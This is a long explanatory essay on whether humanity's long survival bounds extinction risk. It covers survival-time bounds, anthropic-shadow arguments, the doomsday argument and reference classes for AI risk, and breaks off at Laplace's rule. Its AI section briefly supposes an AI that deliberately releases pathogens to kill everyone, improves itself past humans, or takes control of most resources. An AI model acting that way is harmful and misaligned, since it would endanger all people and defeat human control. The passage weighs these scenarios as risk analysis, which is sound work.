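# Does humanity's long survival imply a low risk of extinction from AI?

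## What does surviving for 200,000 years show about extinction risk?

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, through ice ages, epidemics and very large volcanic eruptions, and many people conclude that human extinction is unlikely to happen soon. Scientists and philosophers have discussed this inference, called the argument from survival, mostly in connection with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. Some people now extend it to artificial intelligence (AI). Its strength depends on how much past survival limits the chance of extinction in a coming year or century, and on which dangers were present during that time.

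The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Humans have been around for roughly 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1% in each of them, the chance of surviving them all would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 1 in 540 million. A lower risk is far more plausible than such luck. Ord concludes from this record that the risk was below about 1 in 2,000 per century.

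The argument from long survival relies on a base rate, which is the frequency of an outcome in a set of past cases called the reference class. The base rate depends on which reference class is chosen. Humans have gone extinct in 0 of the past 2,000 centuries, but more than 99% of all species that have ever existed have gone extinct. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), the main study of the question, opens with the second figure. The two figures are consistent because a species can face a tiny risk each year and still be almost sure to vanish over tens of millions of years. Neither figure gives the risk for a particular century. Estimating that risk requires an extinction rate, μ, which is the chance of extinction per year.

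Extinction risk is the probability that no humans remain alive after a stated period. Existential risk also includes a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, such as a ruined civilisation that never recovers. The 200,000 years are evidence about extinction only, because for most of that time there was no civilisation to lose. Natural risk means extinction risk from causes that early humans also faced, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Anthropogenic risk comes from human activity, and its sources include nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI.

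### How the bound works

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used humanity's survival time to bound the natural extinction rate. They could not measure the rate directly, because no human extinction has ever happened. They also chose not to add up the risks from known hazards, since nobody can be sure that a list of hazards is complete. Ord told 80,000 Hours how recent such lists are. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and the idea that one killed the dinosaurs dates from 1980. Survival time doesn't depend on a complete list, because humans lived through 200,000 years of exposure to whatever natural dangers exist, including any that nobody has thought of.

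The model assumes that μ is the same every year, an approximation that fits fossil data on the lifespans of many groups of species. A species then survives any one year with probability 1 − μ. Multiplying this over t years gives, for small μ, the probability that the species' total lifespan T is at least t:

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt)

If the extinction rate μ were 1 in 10,000 a year, the probability of surviving for t = 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion. If it were 1 in 100 million a year, the probability would be 99.8%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use 1 in 100 million as a baseline and calculate the relative likelihood of other rates, which is the probability of surviving this long at a given rate divided by the probability at the baseline. Because survival is almost certain at the baseline, the relative likelihood of any rate μ is approximately e^(−μt).

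To get an upper bound, one decides how small a relative likelihood is too small to accept. With the threshold at 0.1,

e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1, so μ = ln(10)/200,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10^(−5),

which is about 1 in 87,000 a year. Any higher rate makes humanity's survival less than a tenth as probable as it is under the baseline. A threshold of one in a million replaces ln(10) with ln(1,000,000), about 13.8, and gives a looser but much safer bound of 1 in 14,000. The record can also start with the genus *Homo*, the group of species to which modern humans belong, about 2 million years ago. The bound at a relative likelihood of 0.1 then drops to 1 in 870,000.

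The risk over a century is 1 − e^(−100μ), so these three bounds are about 0.12%, 0.7% and 0.012% per century. The table gives the results for all four starting dates in the paper.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Bound at relative likelihood 0.1 | Per century | Bound at one in a million | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 0.12% | 1 in 14,000 a year | 0.7% |
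| *Homo sapiens* fossil, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% | 1 in 23,000 | 0.4% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 0.04% | 1 in 43,000 | 0.2% |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.012% | 1 in 140,000 | 0.07% |

The figure of 200,000 years is conservative. It comes from an earlier dating of the Ethiopian fossils, and *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* (2022) gives them a minimum age of 233,000 years, plus or minus 22,000. Using that age would lower the bound from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 101,000. The 2-million-year record is a weaker guide to the present. Several species of *Homo* lived and died out during that time, and the genus survived as long as at least one of them did, but *Homo sapiens* is now the only species left.

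If the extinction rate varied, the same calculation bounds its average over the whole 200,000 years, so assuming a constant rate is less of a problem than it seems, at least for the distant past. But the last hundred years barely affect that average, so the bound doesn't rule out a much higher rate recently. If the rate had jumped to 1 in 1,000 a year in 1945, the chance of reaching the present would have been only about 8% lower.

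### From relative likelihood to probability

A relative likelihood of 0.1 for an extinction rate means that the evidence is a tenth as probable under that rate as under the rate it is compared with. It does not mean that there is a 10% chance the extinction rate really is that high. *Introduction to the Concept of Likelihood and Its Applications* (Etz, 2018) quotes the underlying rule that data support one hypothesis better than another if the first has the higher likelihood. How probable a hypothesis is after seeing the data (its posterior probability) also depends on how probable it was beforehand (its prior).

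If someone considers only two possible rates, 1 in 87,000 and the baseline of 1 in 100 million, and starts out thinking them equally probable, the survival record leaves the higher rate with a probability of about 9%. If they start at 99 to 1 in favour of the higher rate, multiplying those odds by 0.1 still leaves them at about 10 to 1 in favour. The evidence is much stronger at the stricter threshold, where the higher rate is 1 in 14,000. Someone who starts at 99 to 1 in favour of that rate ends up giving it a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

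The prior still matters when μ can take a range of values. If all values of μ start out equally probable, the posterior probability that μ exceeds 1 in 87,000 is 10%, and the average estimate is 1 in 200,000 a year, or 1 in 2,000 per century, which is Ord's figure. If the prior is instead spread evenly over orders of magnitude, from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100, that probability falls from 10% to about 0.6%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues attach "modest confidence" to the 1 in 87,000 bound and "near certainty" to the 1 in 14,000 bound. Almost anyone can be nearly certain of the looser bound, but modest confidence in the tighter one is fair only for a reader who did not already have strong reasons to expect a high rate.

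### Checks against other evidence

All of this rests on the history of one lineage, and it may be biased because only survivors can look back on their history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model that possible bias separately and compare their bounds with evidence that depends less on human survival. If the bounds are sound, similar species should not die out much faster than the bounds allow, and disasters capable of ending humanity should not happen more often than the bounds allow.

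Estimated extinction rates for other mammals pass this test easily. The highest cited estimate from fossils is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year. Another fossil estimate, for mammals of the past 66 million years, is 0.4. Methods based on molecular family trees give 0.023 for mammals and 0.219 to 0.359 for primates, though other researchers have criticised those methods. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, but their large bodies and slow reproduction may make them more vulnerable.

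Hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives) seem to have died out somewhat faster than mammals in general. The median hominin species spans about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for sampling bias. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. Under the constant-rate model, a median of 620,000 years implies an extinction rate of roughly 1 in 900,000 a year. That is well below the bound of 1 in 87,000 but only just below the bound of 1 in 870,000, which the highest mammal estimate exceeds. The comparison with other species therefore supports the bounds from the 200,000-year record better than it supports the tightest bound, 1 in 870,000.

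Most of the catastrophes that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list happen much less often than the bounds allow. Asteroids at least 1 km across strike about once every 500,000 years, and those at least 5 km across about once every 6 million years. Gamma-ray bursts occur once every 170 million years and nearby supernovae once every 100 million years.

Estimates of how often the largest volcanic eruptions happen differ widely. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) estimated that a magnitude 8 eruption, which ejects a trillion tonnes of material, happens about every 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000. An earlier estimate was 45,000 to 714,000 years. Rougier's estimate is shorter because it allows for rounded magnitudes and for eruptions missing from the geological record. *Global time-size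 distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth* (Papale, 2018) used the databases without these corrections, and its fitted rate for the largest class of eruption works out at about one every 78,000 years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that the rate implied by the 17,000-year figure exceeds their most conservative bound. By their own numbers it falls just short, since 1 in 17,000 is a little less than 1 in 14,000. However, a return time near the low end of the interval would give a rate above that bound, and the central estimate of 1 in 17,000 is about five times the 1 in 87,000 bound. They argue that an eruption of this size need not threaten the species. The worst eruption of the past 2 million years, Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago, and some researchers have argued that it nearly wiped humans out. But archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived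 before and after it, some African climate records show no severe volcanic winter, and most great ape species show no sign of a population crash at the time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede that these data could miss a short, severe disaster with a quick recovery.

The reply seems right, and the higher frequency strengthens it. At one eruption per 17,000 years, humans have lived through about a dozen. The eruptions would exceed the 1 in 87,000 bound only if each had more than about a one in five chance of ending the species. Flood basalts, the vast lava eruptions that geologists link to mass extinctions, occur only once every 20 to 30 million years.

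The frequency of mass extinctions can also be compared with these bounds, even without knowing what caused them. There have been five major mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, fewer than one per 100 million years. Including 13 lesser events raises the frequency to about one per 30 million years, still far below every bound in the table.

### Which risks the bound covers

The bound holds only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. If a risk has fallen, the past rate overstates the present one, so the bound still holds. It may not hold for risks that have risen, and human activity may have made some natural hazards more dangerous. Modern travel could spread a disease worldwide that would once have killed a single isolated population, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack.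 Anyone who claims that natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction must still accept that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk at least 14 times, or 870 times on the tightest bound. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he prefers not to class pandemics as natural risks, because their risk has plausibly been rising.

Baum (2023), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, takes this objection much further and concludes that deep human history provides little insight into the present risk of global catastrophe from natural hazards. For instance, a solar storm could not disable power grids before they existed. But Baum's global catastrophes include the collapse of civilisation, not only extinction, so most of this objection is compatible with a low natural extinction rate.

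Later writers sometimes omit these qualifications. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a Cambridge review of the field, gives the 1 in 870,000 figure as an estimate of the annual probability, but leaves out the relative likelihood on which it depends and the looser bounds from *Homo sapiens* alone. However, it applies the figure only to threats unrelated to human activity, describes anthropogenic threats as far more uncertain, and adds Baum's warning about the fragility of modern civilisation.

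Snyder-Beattie and colleagues claim no bound for human-made threats, and they suspect that these risks are higher than natural ones. They give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most conservative bound on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an illustrative assumption, but surviving 200,000 years without nuclear weapons cannot show that it is too high. The researchers urge the same caution about biotechnology and artificial general intelligence.

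## Does it matter that only survivors can look back?

If humans had died out 100,000 years ago, no one would be here to estimate μ. Anyone who examines the record will therefore find that humanity survived, whether the risk was low or high. This could produce an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. If so, the true natural risk could be well above the bounds.

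Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, raised this worry about life on Earth as a whole. They argued that life's survival for nearly 4 billion years gives a "false sense of security", because observers always find themselves on a planet that has escaped destruction so far. Disasters might sterilise a typical region of space every 10,000 years, and Earth might have been lucky. They therefore estimated the risk from the date Earth formed. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, and from this they calculated that sterilising disasters strike a habitable planet less than once in a billion years. This limit does not generally apply to disasters that new technologies make possible.

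### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named the problem. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that no living observer could find in their own history, and the term also covers the underestimate of risk that supposedly results. The paper uses a toy model from Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), in which an eruption on the scale of Toba happens with probability P in each million years, and humans survive such an eruption with probability Q.

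In their example P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Imagine 2,000 inhabited planets. Over a million years, 1,000 of them have no eruption and keep their inhabitants. The other 1,000 have an eruption, and the inhabitants survive on only 100. That leaves 1,100 inhabited planets, of which 100 have an eruption in their past:

past frequency among survivors = PQ/(1 − P + PQ) = 0.05/0.55 = 1/11

Survivors who estimate the risk from this frequency will put the chance of an eruption at 1 in 11 when it is really 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times too low. The error grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. If nobody can survive the disaster (Q = 0), survivors will never find one in their past, whatever the value of P. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events.

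Ćirković and colleagues apply this to a 1983 argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who reasoned that particle accelerators are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived about 4.5 billion years of more energetic collisions with cosmic rays. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this survival doesn't show that accelerators are safe, since such a disaster would have left nobody to notice it. Most of their examples are natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, whose frequency scientists estimate largely from traces on Earth. They expect less bias where astronomers can count events elsewhere, such as supernovae in other galaxies.

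### Thomas's reply

In the eruption example, we know P and work out what survivors will see. People who estimate risks do the reverse, working from what they see to P. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the case for the shadow confuses these two problems. Long survival, he says, is itself evidence that dangerous eruptions are rare, since frequent eruptions would probably have killed everyone. Among planets that survive, the past frequency also tends to fall below the true rate. The two effects cancel, so the observed frequency remains a good guide to the true rate.

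Here is a small example of how they cancel. Suppose Q is still 0.1, and the inhabitants of a planet look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. They compare two hypotheses, P = 1/2 and P = 1/11.

- The chance of surviving all 11 periods is about 0.14% if P is 1/2 and 39% if P is 1/11. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1.
- Among survivors, the chance of finding exactly one past eruption is about 39% if P is 1/2 and 10% if P is 1/11. This favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1.

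Together these two factors favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. Getting one head in 11 coin flips favours a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by exactly the same ratio. The argument for the shadow uses the factor of 3.9 and leaves out the factor of 281.

The result matches the coin because the chance that none of k eruptions was fatal is Q^k, which does not depend on P. Once the inhabitants have counted the eruptions, they learn nothing more about how often eruptions happen from having survived them. Thomas makes the same point with a man who flips a coin and whose dog sometimes barks when it lands heads. Once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

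Thomas argues that the anthropic shadow seems plausible because of misleading comparisons with ordinary survivorship bias. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. He learns little from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack, because he would have found centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. But if he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have good evidence for the diet. The comparison alone does not show which case humanity's record resembles.

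To settle the question, Thomas imagines two observers, Jack and Jill. Jack lives on Earth, where eruptions could have ended life before he was born. Jill studies Earth's record from Mars, which faces no such danger. If a fatal eruption had happened on Earth, Jill would have found it, so no selection effect distorts her view, and she can estimate the eruption rate from the observed frequency. Jack knows the same history, and both know that the other exists. The only relevant difference is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Given everything they share, these are equally likely whatever the eruption rate is, so neither fact is evidence about it. Jack should therefore reach the same estimate as Jill. He could not have found a fatal eruption in his past, but what he should believe depends on the evidence he has.

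One disputable premise in Thomas's argument is that Jill, before she sees the record, should assign an eruption a probability equal to its known chance. Hardly anyone would object to this for an ordinary coin, but eruptions affect how many people ever live, and on some theories of anthropic reasoning that changes the probability she should assign. Thomas defends the premise and expects it to be controversial.

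### The blue sky and the two guns

*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Toby Crisford, 2022) had already made much the same case by imagining a planet where catastrophes kill nobody, but each has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. Yet they should not correct for this, because a blue sky is also more likely when catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel exactly.

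A defender of the shadow could answer that existence is different from the colour of the sky, since nobody can observe their own non-existence. On this view, a person's existence is never evidence about the risks they survived. Crisford tests the idea with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival is no evidence, the player should not care whether they keep the same gun or switch for a second round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000.

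Jonas Moss, who had defended the opposite view in the comments, came to accept that it is incoherent to ignore the possibility of death when learning from evidence but count it when deciding how to act. He remained uneasy about treating non-existence as something a person could have observed. The roulette case seems decisive for practical purposes, because anyone who treated survival as no evidence of safety would choose far more dangerous guns or planets.

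### Do the main theories of anthropic reasoning agree?

Because Thomas's premise is disputed, the result may depend on which theory one accepts. The two main theories are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SSA, people should reason as if they were a random member of their observer class in the actual world. An observer class is the set of observers among whom one counts oneself, such as all humans who ever live. SIA adds that one's existence favours worlds with more observers.

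In a simplified Cold War example, half of all possible worlds have a high nuclear risk, meaning a cold war would cause extinction with probability 99%. In the other half, the probability is 10%. A cold war happens in half the worlds of each kind. One billion people live before the time of the cold war, and another billion live after it unless humanity has died out.

Someone alive after a cold war can rule out the worlds where it killed everyone. That leaves 1% of the high-risk worlds that had a cold war and 90% of the low-risk ones. Under SSA, the odds move from even to 90 to 1 in favour of low risk. Under SIA, the probability of high risk starts slightly lower, at about 44%, because high-risk worlds contain fewer people on average, but the final odds are the same. The two theories agree because every remaining world contains 2 billion people. The percentages are invented, but the agreement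 doesn't depend on them. Neither theory supports the claim that survival leaves the odds unchanged.

### How long observers take to appear

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far the possible bias could loosen their bounds on the natural extinction rate. They assumed that early humans became observers only after some further step, such as the development of language, writing or science, and modelled the time this step takes in four ways.

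| Model | How observers appear | Effect on the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In one chance step, equally likely at any time | Loosens them by less than a factor of two |
| 2 | In one chance step that becomes more likely over time | Severe only if early observers are almost impossible |
| 3 | In several chance steps, one after another | Severe only if early observers are almost impossible |
| 4 | After a fixed waiting time | Destroys them if the wait is close to 200,000 years |

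Under Model 1, the 1 in 87,000 bound rises to about 1 in 51,000 at worst, and the 1 in 14,000 bound to about 1 in 12,000. The effect is small because a high extinction rate leaves little time for observers to appear. Suppose the step that produces observers would take a million years on average, but species typically die out after 1,000 years. The few species that complete it will do so after about 1,000 years, so their observers will look back on a short history, and a record of 200,000 years would still be surprising.

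A fixed waiting time removes this possibility. If observers always need 200,000 years to appear, all of them will find a record at least that long, even if nearly every species dies out first. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed wait is implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have had only about a 1 in 485 million chance of lasting this long, although their paper gives 1 in 200 million. Anyone who believes that humanity was this lucky must also believe that science was even less likely to arise early. They consider that far too confident, and they point to art and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before the widespread shift to such behaviour in Europe and western Asia. This suggests that the timing of cultural development was flexible, though people who can make symbolic art may still be far from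 being able to date fossils.

Thomas objects that even this test leaves out evidence. It asks how probable a 200,000-year record is, given that humans became observers at some point. But a species with a high extinction rate would probably have died out before producing any observers, so the fact that humans became observers is itself evidence of a low rate. The full evidence is that humans have survived to the present time t and have become observers by now. Its probability is

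F(t) × e^(−μt),

where F(t) is the chance that a species which survives to time t has produced observers by then. For natural risks, F(t) doesn't depend on μ, so it drops out when one compares extinction rates. What remains is e^(−μt), the formula behind the original bounds. On this analysis the bounds do not loosen at all, even with a fixed waiting time.

Thomas's objection seems correct, but it makes little difference to estimates of natural risk. Even the test he criticises barely changes the bounds unless the waiting time is almost fixed. He applies the same reasoning to Tegmark and Bostrom, where the full evidence also gives a tighter limit. At the 5% threshold, the lower bound on the average time between sterilising disasters rises from 2.5 billion years to 4.5 billion.

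### What would rescue the shadow?

Crisford found one way to make the shadow argument work, which requires two assumptions. The first is that a very large number of planets have inhabitants. On some of those planets, the inhabitants will then survive a million years even if catastrophes are common, so it is unsurprising that somebody is around to look back. The second is that a person's observer class contains only observers at the same point in their planet's history. Under SSA, a person is then certain to find themselves at that point regardless of the catastrophe rate, so survival is no longer evidence about that rate and nothing cancels the 5.5-fold correction.

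The first assumption is plausible, but the second is hard to justify. It isn't clear what "the same point" means for aliens, since it could refer to the age of their planet or the time since they acquired language. With a broader reference class, being at a late date is again evidence of a low rate, though the doomsday argument then complicates the result. The shadow also vanishes under SIA. This defence of the shadow works only if the unknown rate is common to all the planets. If some planets are safe and others dangerous, most late observers live on the safe ones, so a long record is again evidence that one's own planet is safe.

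In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Alexey Turchin and two anonymous coauthors defend the anthropic shadow and draw a different warning from it, which they call anthropic fragility. They compare Earth to an overinflated balloon that has not yet burst. A catastrophe may be long overdue because some quantity has been building up towards an unknown threshold. A small human action could then set off a disaster that nature alone might not cause for millions of years. Their main example is runaway global warming.

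This argument works only if the shadow is strong, because otherwise Earth's long survival is evidence that no such catastrophe is overdue. Turchin and his coauthors answer that SIA cannot remove the shadow if all habitable planets share some minimum level of danger. That is possible, but survival alone gives no reason to believe that the shared danger is high. Evidence for that would have to come from elsewhere, such as climate models. Part of their warning holds even if there is no shadow, because people can push the climate or other systems in ways that have never happened before, and Earth's past survival doesn't show that those changes are safe.

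A recent computer simulation of 100,000 worlds confirms that survivors' records are biased when the true disaster rate is fixed and known to the programmer, but this does not support the shadow. Each world starts with ten people, grows, and suffers random disasters that kill between 2% and 100% of its population. When disasters can do lasting damage, the average observer who relies on their own history puts the chance of the worst survivable disasters at about half its true value. The observers do not know the true rate, though, and they never use their own survival as evidence about it. To support the shadow, the simulation would have to vary the disaster rate between runs and show that observers with a given record usually face a higher rate than the record suggests.

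### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed a separate argument for high risk, the doomsday argument, which doesn't rely on past catastrophes. It is based on a person's place in the order of all human births. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. If the total eventually reaches many trillions, people alive today are among the very first, which would be an improbable coincidence according to the argument.

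Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that 200 billion humans will ever live and a 99% chance that 200 trillion will. Under SSA, with all humans as the observer class, the chance of having any particular early birth rank is 1 in 200 billion in the first case and 1 in 200 trillion in the second. The person's rank is therefore 1,000 times more probable if the total is small. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 1,000 gives about 10 to 1, so the probability of the smaller total rises from 1% to about 91%.

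SIA cancels this shift. It first multiplies the odds of the larger population by 1,000, because that population contains 1,000 times as many observers. Taking the birth rank into account then divides those odds by 1,000, which returns the person's estimate to 1%. The answer here depends on the choice between SSA and SIA because the possible worlds differ in total population, unlike those in the Cold War example.

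Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, disputes that SIA solves the problem. SIA favours a universe with more observers in total, but those observers could be spread over many short-lived civilisations. Simpson therefore argues that people cannot use SIA to infer how large their own civilisation will become. He calculates a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2% a year, or roughly 18% over a century, by making a particular assumption about how the sizes of civilisations vary and treating humans as typical of observers across the universe.

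These foundations remain unsettled. Adlam argues in *Questioning Self-Location* that there is often no rationally compelling way to assign probabilities to which observer one is, and the doomsday argument depends on such probabilities. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes another method, closely related to SSA, that takes into account how a particular observer came to be the one reasoning. A reader who is unsure between SSA and SIA should give the doomsday argument some weight, but much less than the jump to 91% suggests.

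Even if sound, the argument doesn't show what will end humanity. Simpson's figure of 0.2% a year is 28 times the most conservative bound on natural risk, so nearly all of that risk would have to come from dangers that have arisen or grown recently. But the calculation uses only the number of people born so far, so it gives no reason to assign the risk to AI rather than to nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens.

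## Does the survival record apply to AI?

The bounds on natural risk hold up against the worry about selection effects, but they limit only an average over the whole record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a version of their formula for an extinction rate that changes over time. The probability of surviving to time t is then

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−R),

where R is the accumulated risk, meaning the yearly rate μ summed over all the years up to t. At a relative likelihood of 0.1, R can be at most ln(10), or about 2.3. Spread evenly over 200,000 years, that is the familiar 1 in 87,000 a year.

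The risk need not have been spread evenly. A danger that appeared 20 years ago and has carried a 1% risk every year since then adds 0.2 to R, and humanity had an 82% chance of surviving it. At 5% a year, it would add 1, and the chance of survival would still be 37%. Only a rate above about 11.5% a year would raise R above 2.3 within 20 years. The other 199,980 years don't affect this calculation, because the danger did not exist then.

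If only AI systems more capable than today's could cause extinction, humanity's past survival is compatible with any level of risk from them, because that danger has not yet begun. Anyone who infers from long survival that AI is safe must therefore assume that AI resembles something humans have already survived.

### Could AI kill only in familiar ways?

That assumption has some support. An AI that killed everyone might do so through disease, famine, violence or environmental damage, and humans have lived with all of these for 200,000 years. The record limits how dangerous they could have been before AI. By the same reasoning as for natural disease, if AI-designed disease posed a 1% annual risk of extinction, AI would have to multiply the earlier risk from disease by at least 140, or by at least 8,700 on the tightest bound.

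The record can't show whether such a factor is realistic. A natural epidemic has no aim and tends to die out when it runs short of people to infect. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a survey of past cases that might be compared with superhuman AI, Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) points out that killing every human by accident is hard and that goal-seeking behaviour makes extinction more likely. An AI trying to kill everyone could release several pathogens at once and then look for survivors. Still, the familiar-channels argument requires anyone with a high estimate to explain what AI would add to disease or famine, since neither has come close to a 1% yearly risk of extinction without it.

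### Which past cases resemble AI?

Freitas-Groff's survey won a second prize in a contest on AI risk run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He collected several reference classes and worked out how often extinction, or something comparable, occurred in each. The table gives his estimates of the chance of human extinction within 50 years of the arrival of superhuman AI. The means depend on weights he chose by judgement.

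| Reference class | Past cases | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovae, biological attacks, nuclear war and others | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |
| Current AI systems | Recorded AI incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Product defects | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | Near 0 to 58.5% |
| Past technologies | Inventions that might have seemed to threaten extinction | 3.9% | 0.6 to 6.3% |
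| More capable species | Extinctions after humans, other primates or invasive mammals appeared | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

The highest mean is about 1,200 times the lowest. For comparison, Ord's figure from the survival record, 1 in 2,000 per century, would give 0.025% over 50 years.

**Past technologies.** AI is a technology, and no technology has yet ended humanity, but the risk this implies for AI depends on how one counts technologies. Freitas-Groff listed inventions for which he could imagine a path to an extinction-like catastrophe. Under his prior, if n such inventions have not caused extinction, the next one has a 1/(2n + 2) probability of doing so. That is 5% if he groups the inventions into nine broad categories and 0.6% if he counts 81 separate inventions. He considers these estimates too high because they start from even odds of extinction and ignore everything else people know about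 it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that invariably destroys the civilisation that invents it. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe argue that humanity has so far avoided a black ball through luck rather than care. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he did not know how hard a bomb would be to build. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If it had needed only glass, metal and a battery, anyone could have destroyed a city.

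A long run of harmless inventions is still evidence that black balls are rare in the urn. It is weaker evidence about the next invention if inventions are becoming more powerful, and people disagree about whether they are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage. Bostrom and van der Merwe leave open whether the urn contains a black ball. Their definition of a black ball also covers the destruction of civilisation, which some people might survive.

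**More capable species.** People who worry about AI often compare humanity's position with that of animals after humans appeared. Freitas-Groff uses one estimate that half of all large animal species died out soon after humans arrived. He then asks whether humans are the right comparison, since other clever animals have not had this effect. Averaging over the eight living great ape species lowers the figure from 50% to about 6%, and averaging over 450 primate species lowers it to 0.1%.

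Extinct relatives of humans are a closer comparison. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that the human lineage probably drove some other hominins to extinction, which they call "an early form of anthropogenic extinction risk". Neanderthals split from the human line about 588,000 years ago. A Neanderthal who knew this 45,000 years ago could have used the survival formula to put the extinction rate below 1 in 236,000 a year, which allows at most about a 2% chance of extinction over the next 5,000 years. But their long survival was good evidence only about old dangers, not about a new competitor, and they were gone by about 40,000 years ago.

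That example is chosen with hindsight, and many species have lived alongside humans without dying out. People also design AI and can test it before they rely on it, which animals could not do with humans. Freitas-Groff mentions this as a reason his species figures might be too high. But he leans slightly towards thinking they are too low, because an AI might improve itself until it is much further ahead of humans than humans are ahead of apes.

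**Human conquests.** Small groups of people with better weapons or organisation have often taken control of much larger populations, so a more capable group can take power without starting out with most of the resources. But conquered peoples have usually survived, even after terrible losses, partly because conquerors wanted their labour and taxes or married into their families. Freitas-Groff considered including vanished indigenous peoples but left them out because the figures include many peoples who were absorbed or assimilated. Conquest is therefore better evidence about losing control than about extinction, and an AI that did not need human labour would lack one of the conquerors' main reasons to keep people alive.

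*Precedents for the Unprecedented* matches thirteen ways that superintelligent AI could go wrong with concrete precedents. Such precedents can show that a type of disaster is possible, but estimating its base rate would also require counting the cases where nothing went wrong.

AI belongs to all of these classes at once, since it is a technology, a product and possibly a more capable rival. Choosing one class requires deciding which features of AI determine whether it kills people, and the base rate was supposed to help answer that question. Critics call the resulting exchange of comparisons "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff accepts the criticism in part but argues that comparing classes still shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. For example, the more weight people give to what humans did to animals, the more concerned they will be about AI.

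His combined estimates of extinction from AI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That range is too wide to support a firm conclusion, though it counts against both near-certain safety and near-certain extinction. His estimates of how much of humanity's resources AI would control are higher, from 5% to 60%. An existential catastrophe in which people survive but permanently lose control may therefore be more likely than extinction.

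### What does the nuclear age show?

Nuclear weapons provide the best test of how well humanity survives a danger it created. The United States tested the first one in July 1945, and humanity has survived the 81 years since. If we exclude extinction rates that would have given humanity less than a 10% chance of surviving this long (a relative likelihood below 0.1), we rule out only rates above ln(10)/81, or about 2.8% a year. A rate just under that limit would give a 94% chance of extinction within a century, so the nuclear record doesn't rule out an enormous risk.

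A common way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened S times in T trials, the rule puts its probability in the next trial at

(S + 1)/(T + 2).

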